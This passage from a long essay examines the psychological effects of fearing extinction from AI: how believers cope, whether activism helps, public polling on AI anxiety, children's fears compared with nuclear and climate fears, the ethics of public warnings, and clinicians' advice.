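Prior mental illness makes this distress harder to interpret. *Mental Health Resources Tailored for EAs* says that trying to live up to effective altruism worsened its writer's existing tendencies. Scammell and DivineMango (2023), who compiled advice for people frightened by AI, warn that discussing the subject can aggravate existing conditions.

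People who are already distressed may also be drawn to the belief that AI will cause a catastrophe. A depressed person already expects the future to be bad, and a prediction of extinction provides a reason. An anxious person is likely to read more about a threat and therefore to find the forums where people discuss it.

The belief can also attract happier people. Rodriguez felt something like a high when she first became convinced, because she had learned something important that few people took seriously and could now help. Therapists told her that this is common, and that a constant low-level sense of emergency often follows, then burnout. Hamiel (2026) offers a more hostile explanation in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*. He says believers live in bubbles, have absorbed too many films about murderous robots, and exaggerate to please an audience. He uses "psychosis" as an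 insult rather than a diagnosis. His account might explain why some people talk confidently about doom, but it poorly explains those who keep quiet and lose sleep.

To find out how much of this distress comes from expecting a catastrophe, researchers would need to follow people from before they encountered the argument for one, then compare those who came to believe it with colleagues who did similar work under similar conditions but didn't. No such study seems to exist.

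### How believers advise one another to cope

Much of the community's advice is about planning sensibly despite the forecast. Justis, a writer in Scammell and DivineMango's collection, argues that a 2% chance of an AI apocalypse should affect the decision to have a child about as much as other risks do. Americans still have children despite having about a 1% chance of dying in a car crash and a 14% chance of dying of cancer.

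That argument depends on how likely a person thinks extinction is. Someone who sees a 10% chance of it within ten years should value retirement savings about as if they earned one percentage point less each year, which is a poor reason to stop saving. At 90%, the equivalent loss is about 21% a year, which no ordinary investment makes up for. Soares's decision is therefore consistent with his forecast, but most people who worry about AI are much less certain than he is and would be unwise to copy him.

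Other advice is about effort. Anna Salamon, another contributor to the collection, agrees that AI is an emergency but thinks few people can help by exhausting themselves now. Greenberg makes the same point about athletes, who need rest to win. Duncan Sabien suggests judging oneself by whether one did one's best, since nobody controls the outcome. Sabien's advice would comfort someone who feels responsible for saving the world, but probably not someone who believes their best is never enough.

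Greenberg also advises limiting news, and subscribes to a service that sends him one story a day. He gives the example of a friend who is terrified of flying but flies often. The friend checks the weather obsessively and cancels if it is not perfect, so he learns from each safe flight only that flying is safe when he is vigilant. Checking every AI announcement may keep fear going in the same way. Unlike flying, AI may be dangerous, but Rodriguez points out that reading one more post doesn't make anybody safer. People who work on AI need some news, and Greenberg suggests they choose a few reliable sources and ignore the rest.

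Greenberg is more doubtful about a standard exercise from cognitive behavioural therapy, in which patients weigh the evidence for and against a frightening thought, because his listeners have usually done this already and concluded that the danger is real. He is right that a therapist who assumes the fear is irrational will lose such a patient's trust. But some of these beliefs deserve checking, and he says that anyone *certain* of doom is overconfident. A therapist could question that certainty without settling the argument about AI. Greenberg also asks people to imagine a dial that controls how much fear they feel, and to choose a setting. Rodriguez would turn hers down a long way but not to zero.

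The advice to accept uncertainty can conflict with Yudkowsky's. Rodriguez concentrates on the possible futures in which her work could make a difference, because she can do nothing about the others. Yudkowsky warned against almost exactly this, because people who make one convenient assumption on the grounds that otherwise "we're all dead anyway" tend to make more, until they are planning for a world that hardly resembles the real one. A plan that relies on three independent assumptions, each with a 20% chance of being true, fits less than 1% of possible futures. Rodriguez's approach is sound as long as she remembers how likely her chosen futures are, and she seems to, since she says she still feels sad about the others.

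The oldest advice in the collection comes from C. S. Lewis, who wrote about the atomic bomb in the 1940s. At a Bay Area gathering in December 2022, Clara Collier, who later criticized Yudkowsky and Soares's book, read a passage in which Lewis says that if the bomb is coming, people should be "doing sensible and human things" when it arrives, such as teaching, bathing the children or playing darts. Lewis had no plan for preventing nuclear war, so his advice may be less suited to people who work on AI than to people who can do little about it.

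These suggestions mostly rest on personal experience and on therapy for other problems. Nobody appears to have tested them on people who fear extinction from AI.

### Whether activism helps

Several of Greenberg's respondents said their anxiety fell once they began working on the problem. A couple complained that the survey asked how much the work had harmed their mental health but gave them no way to say it had helped. Greenberg compares this to behavioural activation, an effective treatment for depression in which patients start doing worthwhile things again before they feel like it. Protest might work in a similar way, and it also provides company. But people who felt worse because of the work may have quit and never seen the survey.

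Climate activists have faced the question of whether activism eases distress for longer than AI activists have. In a 2022 study, Sarah Schwartz, Laelia Benoit, Susan Clayton and colleagues surveyed 284 students in the United States. Students whose anxiety about climate change interfered with their thinking and daily life tended to have more symptoms of depression, but this link was weaker among those who took part in collective action, such as campaigning with others. It was not weaker among those who took individual action, such as recycling. The researchers surveyed the students only once, so collective action may have protected them, or the more depressed students may have been less likely to take part.

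An experiment by the psychologists Malte Klar and Tim Kasser, published in 2009, avoids that problem. They randomly assigned some students to write to their college cafeteria about ethical issues such as fair trade, and others to write about the quality of the food. The first group felt more energetic afterwards. The result may not apply to people who spend years trying to prevent extinction, because writing one letter is a much smaller commitment.

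For a study published in 2015, Cher Weixia Chen and Paul Gorski interviewed 22 long-serving American social justice and human rights activists who had burned out. The activists described exhaustion, illness and despair, and blamed infighting and a culture of martyrdom that made looking after oneself seem selfish. Because Chen and Gorski chose people who had burned out, their study can't show how common burnout is among activists.

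Together these studies suggest that acting with others can relieve distress, but that infighting or an expectation of constant sacrifice can undo the benefit. A member of Scientist Rebellion, a climate group whose members risk jail, gave LessWrong readers a similar account. Despair had paralysed so many members that it threatened the campaign. The group responded with mental health training and events, and asked members which kinds of action they could keep up for another decade. In this activist's experience, people could carry on without being optimistic.

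Stop AI has been trying something similar since Kirchner disappeared. Wynd Kaufmyn told Morgan that members of Extinction Rebellion were mentoring the group in what they call "regenerative culture", in which activists deliberately look after one another. Stop AI's last public event of 2025 was a "Vigil for Humanity" outside San Francisco's City Hall, where members carried lanterns and prayed for the protection of all human lives, including those of people who work at AI companies.

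## Anxiety about AI among the general public

Most people who came across Jacob Coxon's warning in September 2026 had never been to an AI protest or read a forum post about extinction. Axios wrote that an "online panic" broke out that week as millions of people discovered that AI researchers routinely estimate the odds of human extinction. But frightened posts are easy to find after any alarming news, and they don't show whether the people who wrote them slept badly or how long that lasted.

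### What therapists have heard

Candice Thompson, a psychotherapist in Silicon Valley, told the *New York Times* for a 1 October article that fears about AI had become a regular part of her workday. *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* (Coleman, 2026) quotes her as saying that she had "never seen an existential threat like this" in her career, and that it affected "even my clients who are not working in tech".

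In a later interview, Thompson talked mostly about work, although "existential threat" sounds like extinction. *Workers Are Struggling With The AI Boom, Psychotherapist Says* (Mousicos, 2026) describes Thompson's clients as technology founders, executives and workers. Thompson said that they were under pressure from talk of job losses and the need to keep earning, and that some disliked what their employers had become in the rush to sell AI. Another therapist, Mark Wilkes, used the term "techistential dread" in the *Deseret News* to mean the dizziness of not knowing whether a new technology will help or hurt, which is also much broader than a fear that everyone will die.

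Thompson has focused on technology for two years and works in the region where many AI companies are based, so she probably hears about AI sooner and more often than most therapists. The American Psychiatric Association's *Annual Mental Health Poll Finds Americans Anxious About Current Events* (2026) also reports that only 28% of American adults had talked to a mental health professional in the past year. Coleman expects the number of people who bring such fears to therapy to "rise exponentially", but a caseload is not enough evidence for that prediction.

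### How many people are anxious

One in four Americans feels anxious about AI, according to KIRO 7's *Survey* (2026), an article that Anna Borges wrote for Thriveworks. Thriveworks sells therapy, and the article offers coping tips from therapists, so the company benefits if readers think the anxiety is common and treatable. Borges links the anxiety to job security, privacy, climate change and "existential dread", so the figure does not measure how many people fear extinction.

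Polls that asked different questions from Thriveworks's found both higher and lower rates of anxiety. In the American Psychiatric Association's April 2026 poll of 2,201 adults, 53% were somewhat or very anxious about the impact of emerging technology, including AI, up from 44% a year earlier. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a survey of 1,505 adults that Elon University ran in May. Among the AI users in that survey, 13% felt anxious "always or very often" when they thought about AI, while 45% felt curious that often.

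These figures are compatible because people can easily be "somewhat anxious" about something a pollster has just mentioned without feeling anxious very often. Leaving out people who avoid AI probably also lowers the Elon figure, since researchers at Chapman University, who run an annual survey of Americans' fears, found that heavy AI users worry less.

The April and May polls also came too early to show any effect of the September warnings. So did *Stress in America™ 2026* (2026) from the American Psychological Association, a separate organisation that represents psychologists. According to Scienmag's *APA survey finds U.S. adults report stress, social withdrawal and AI support* (2026), the Harris Poll questioned 3,132 adults between 29 July and 24 August, finishing 15 days before Coxon's thread. The cost of living was a significant source of stress for 77% and the future of the nation for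 74%. A year earlier, 57% had reported stress related to AI, according to HeartMath's *Summary* of the 2025 report, so many people were stressed about AI well before September.

After the warnings, pollsters mostly asked people for their opinions. The titles of YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, which reports a poll of 18 to 21 September, and YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* suggest that concern grew in both the United States and Britain. But people can become more concerned without their health getting worse, and no survey seems to have measured symptoms in the same people before and after September.

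A modest rise in illness would also be hard to detect. Suppose that a fifth of American adults already had serious symptoms of anxiety, and that the warnings raised this by one percentage point, or about 2.7 million people. Two separate surveys the size of the Harris one, taken before and after the warnings, would probably not show the change, because chance can easily move such a figure by up to two points. The lack of a visible epidemic is therefore some evidence against a huge effect, but not against a small one.

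### Jobs, meaning, misinformation and extinction

"AI anxiety" covers several fears that have little in common except their subject.

Fear of losing work is the easiest AI anxiety to measure, because people know what job loss would mean for them. In Gallup's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (2026), 27% of workers feared that technology would make their own job obsolete, up seven points in a year. More people worry about other people's jobs than about their own. In Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025), 49.2% were afraid or very afraid of AI replacing people in the workforce, while 44.6% were afraid of being unemployed for any reason.

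Fear of losing meaning shows the same gap between how people see themselves and how they see everyone else. In the Elon survey, 64% chose the statement that AI would "undermine our sense of purpose and meaning in life" by replacing people in most tasks over an equally sweeping optimistic one. Respondents had to pick one, so the 64% must include people with no firm view. Among AI users, 52% said AI had improved their own motivation to learn new skills and 5% said it had worsened it. Only 7% often felt obsolete. These answers look more like pessimism about society than personal despair, though people may be poor judges of how AI affects them.

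Worry about misinformation is harder to separate from worry about politics. HeartMath's summary puts the share of people stressed by misleading information at 69%, but people were spreading such information long before chatbots. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that AI "harming the political process" ranked third among Americans' fears in the 2026 Chapman survey, conducted in the spring, behind corrupt officials and another world war. AI "hurting the economy" ranked seventh. It was the first year any fear about AI had reached the top ten.

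Few of these sources measure concern about extinction separately from other concerns about AI. Quinnipiac's poll at the end of September did, as did another poll two weeks earlier. A Common Dreams headline said the earlier poll showed that most Americans "fear" AI could end humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), apparently about the same poll, says that about two-thirds saw a moderate risk. Seeing a risk is different from fearing it, since most adults would agree that there is some risk of a fatal car crash and still drive to work.

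YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who worried about this rose from 42% to 61% between 2023 and 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. The difference suggests that many people's answers partly express what they think of the AI industry and the politicians who support it. Both groups saw the same AI progress over those years, so worry should have risen in both if it were mainly a gut reaction to hearing that one might die.

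### Scales, sleep and daily life

Psychologists have validated scales of AI anxiety, but the one that Hajek and colleagues translated for their German survey has no question about extinction. Jian Li and Jin-Song Huang's *Dimensions of Artificial Intelligence Anxiety* (2020) proposes a broader set of eight kinds of anxiety, including job replacement, privacy, learning and existential risk, which allows researchers to score anxiety about existential risk separately.

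None of this shows whether the worry interferes with anyone's life. The Climate Change Anxiety Scale, which Susan Clayton and Bryan Karazsia published in 2020, measures this kind of interference by having people rate how often thinking about climate change makes it hard for them to sleep, concentrate or get their work done. Adapting it to AI would take little more than a change of subject, but nobody seems to have validated a version for fear of extinction.

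The closest research on sleep is about using AI rather than fearing it. In the 2023 paper *No Person Is an Island*, Pok Man Tang and colleagues reported that employees who worked more with AI systems were lonelier, and that this loneliness was linked to insomnia and more drinking after work.

### Torres and the "existential mood"

The philosopher Émile Torres thinks the phenomenon is wider than individual anxiety. In *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral* (2026), Torres uses "existential mood" to mean a public mood that arises from the answers a society takes for granted about whether human extinction is possible, how probable it is, whether it is becoming more probable, whether it could happen soon, and what could cause it.

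In the 2024 book *Human Extinction*, Torres argues that for most of Western history nearly everyone assumed humanity was indestructible. Christianity made extinction close to unthinkable because it had no place in God's plan. That changed in the nineteenth century, as belief declined and physicists discovered the second law of thermodynamics, which implied that the Earth would one day become uninhabitable. People found this prospect bleak but not urgent. Torres traces later moods to nuclear weapons, which made extinction possible within hours, and to the suspicion around the turn of this century that new technologies would bring worse dangers than any known before.

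The idea helps to explain why a warning like Coxon's could spread so quickly, since his readers already believed that humanity can die out. It also suggests that AI is only one source of such dread. The friend who told Torres that "every day feels like a funeral" was speaking in about 2017, years before ChatGPT.

But Torres's evidence for the earlier moods comes mainly from poets, physicists and philosophers, who may have felt differently from the general public. Modern surveys could test the idea directly by asking Torres's questions, and the results so far are mixed. Most Americans accept that AI could threaten human survival, yet only 27% in the poll by *The Argument* thought extinction likely. In the Harris survey, 72% said that bad news no longer shocked them as much as it used to. That seems closer to numbness than dread, and the cost of groceries and rent probably contributed more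 to it than AI did.

### Children, teenagers and the bomb

Almost every survey described so far questioned only adults. Children have more at stake, because a disaster within ten years would deprive them of most of their lives, and they can do less to prevent it. They also have less practice at judging whether an adult's frightening claims are right. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Walton Family Foundation of people aged 13 to 28, about four in ten said that AI made them anxious. The question was about AI in general, so a 15-year-old who gave that answer might have been thinking about exams. There seems to be no good study of how many children fear extinction from AI, or of how that fear affects them.

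Researchers have studied young people's fear of earlier threats, including nuclear war. Between 1978 and 1980, the psychiatrists William Beardslee and John Mack gave questionnaires to about 1,100 American school students for the American Psychiatric Association. Many wrote that the threat of nuclear war disturbed them, and some doubted that they had a future. The students were not a representative sample, and the questionnaire itself prompted them to think about nuclear war.

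Monitoring the Future, a survey that puts the same questions to American high-school seniors every year, avoided both problems. The share of boys who said they often worried about nuclear war rose from about 7% in the mid-1970s to about 31% in 1982. It then declined as the decade went on. This is the kind of series that is missing for AI, and it shows that even widespread fear of annihilation can fade in a few years. (The weapons did not go away, so the fear was evidently following the news and not just the danger.)

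After long conversations with American children in the 1980s, the child psychiatrist Robert Coles concluded that nuclear fear was strongest among children of well-off parents who campaigned against the bomb, and that poorer children had more pressing fears. If he was right, the children most at risk of anxiety about AI are probably those whose parents work in AI or campaign against it, and a national survey would include very few of them.

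The strongest evidence on whether nuclear fear did lasting harm comes from Finland. For *Fear of Nuclear War Increases the Risk of Common Mental Disorders Among Young Adults* (2004), Kari Poikolainen and colleagues asked teenagers about this fear in the early 1990s and followed them up five years later. Those who had often feared nuclear war had roughly double the odds of a disorder such as depression or anxiety, after the researchers adjusted for several other risk factors. The word "increases" in the title goes a little too far, because a teenager with an anxious temperament is more likely both to fear a war and to become ill later, and statistical adjustment rarely removes all of that effect.

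Fear of nuclear war seldom led to action. In 1987 the psychologist Susan Fiske reviewed the research on American adults and found that the typical person favoured a nuclear freeze, seldom thought about nuclear war and did nothing about it. People who became activists tended to believe that political action could work.

### The climate survey

In 2021 Caroline Hickman and colleagues published *Climate Anxiety in Children and Young People and Their Beliefs About Government Responses to Climate Change*, a survey of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25, 1,000 in each of ten countries. They found that 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change and that 56% agreed that "humanity is doomed". Over 45% said that these feelings harmed daily activities such as eating, sleeping, studying or spending time with friends. That share ranged from about a quarter in the United States to about three-quarters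 in India.

The survey behind those alarming figures has weaknesses. Respondents came from an online panel, the questions were not a validated clinical scale, and the campaign group Avaaz paid for the fieldwork. A young person who ticked "sleeping" could have had one bad night after a flood or months of insomnia. The survey also ran only once, during the Covid pandemic, when young people had other reasons to feel doomed.

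Young people who thought their government was failing them were more distressed, and many of those who had tried to talk about climate change said others had dismissed them. If the same is true of AI, an adult who tells a worried teenager that it is all hype could make things worse, even if the adult believes it.

A 2022 study by Charles Ogunbode and colleagues measured whether worry led to action, which Hickman and colleagues had not done. It covered over 12,000 people, mostly students, in 32 countries. Greater climate anxiety went with poorer mental wellbeing in 31 of the countries, with greener everyday behaviour in 24, and with activism in only 12. Protest seems to have depended on whether people had a realistic way to take part.

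Fear of extinction from AI depends mostly on trusting certain experts, which may make it easier to put out of mind than nuclear war or climate change. By the 1980s most people had seen film of Hiroshima, and many of Hickman's respondents had lived through floods or fires. But unlike nuclear weapons, AI is something children use for homework, so a child who believes it will kill everyone will encounter it every day.

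### Is it wrong to frighten the public?

People who want more restraint argue that the harm from a warning is immediate and the benefit speculative. Gerard Hastings, Martine Stead and John Webb made a similar case against frightening health campaigns in 2004. Volunteers in an experiment agree to see an upsetting message and can ask questions afterwards, but a poster or broadcast also reaches people who haven't agreed to see it, including those least able to act on it. A smoker can respond to a health warning by quitting, but a 12-year-old who reads that everyone may be dead by 2030 can't do anything comparable, and whoever posted the warning won't know that the child saw it.

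The argument against withholding a warning is that it treats adults like children. In a 1961 survey by Donald Oken, for example, about 90% of American physicians preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer, mainly to spare them distress. In a 1979 survey that repeated Oken's questions, 97% preferred to tell them. The news was still painful, but doctors had come to accept that patients are entitled to it because they have decisions to make about their own lives. The argument is even stronger when the person withholding the warning is helping to create the danger. If senior people at AI companies do hide their fear, as Coxon wrote, they are sparing the public some anxiety by denying it a say in the matter.

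Sociologists who study disasters, beginning with Enrico Quarantelli in the 1950s, have found that mass panic is rare and that people who learn of a danger usually behave sensibly and help one another. Officials still often predict panic to justify not telling the public about a danger. The research is mostly about fires, floods and earthquakes, where there is something obvious to do.

The comparison with doctors also shows what is wrong with many warnings about AI. A doctor who tells a patient about cancer has seen the scan, gives the odds as honestly as possible, discusses what can be done, and does not announce it to the patient's children. Sincerity would not excuse a doctor who skipped the scan. By that standard, an AI researcher who believes there is a 10% chance of extinction should say so publicly, because silence would deprive people of a choice that belongs to them. The researcher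 should also say that the number is a judgment, that informed colleagues disagree with it, and what an ordinary reader could do. Most of this would not make the warning less frightening to a sensible adult, but it would make the warning more likely to be useful.

Frightening children is much harder to justify than frightening adults. Children cannot vote, so a warning distresses them while giving them hardly any choice about what happens. Campaigners can avoid targeting children, though it is nearly impossible to warn parents on social media without children seeing the message.

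### What clinicians recommend

Two sources offer advice on coping with fear or anxiety, none of it specific to extinction. Borges's article for Thriveworks suggests keeping a journal, challenging negative thoughts and concentrating on human experiences. The Chapman researchers, in Popular Science's *What Americans fear most in 2025*, recommend limiting exposure to the news, reading up on whatever one fears, learning to recognise people who exploit fear, and building a community, because isolation makes fear worse.

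The evidence for advice on coping with this anxiety is uneven. In 2006, Joanne Frattaroli pooled 146 randomised studies of writing about one's troubles and found a very small benefit. The case for limiting news rests partly on a study by Alison Holman, Dana Rose Garfin and Roxane Silver of reactions to the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing. People who followed the coverage for six or more hours a day reported more acute stress than people who had been at or near the bombing. Distressed people may also watch more news, so the coverage may not have caused all of that stress. Reading up on the danger could make anxiety about AI worse, because a frightened person who searches for p(doom) will soon find people who put the probability of catastrophe above 90%.

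Acceptance and commitment therapy looks more suitable. Patients learn to notice frightening thoughts without fighting or acting on them, and to spend their time on what matters to them anyway. A therapist can therefore treat the fear without arguing that AI is safe. The American Psychological Association's *Struggling with your career?* (2026) links a programme based on this therapy to better wellbeing and less distress in people facing difficulties at work. Thompson's clients have similar problems, but this evidence does not come from people who expect to die.

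Many worried people will ask a chatbot instead. In the Harris survey, 47% of AI users had used AI in a role like a mental health professional's. Arthur Evans, head of the American Psychological Association, said such tools may help but can't replace a clinician's judgment or human company.

The most useful evidence about children comes from a study of climate change. Maria Ojala surveyed 293 Swedish 12-year-olds for *How Do Children Cope with Global Climate Change?* (2012). Children who coped by thinking about what they could do themselves were more engaged with the problem but tended to feel worse. Those who found meaning or hope in the situation, for example by trusting that scientists and other adults were working on it, were engaged and also happier. A parent can honestly tell a child that many people are trying to make AI safe, and that preventing a catastrophe is a job for adults.
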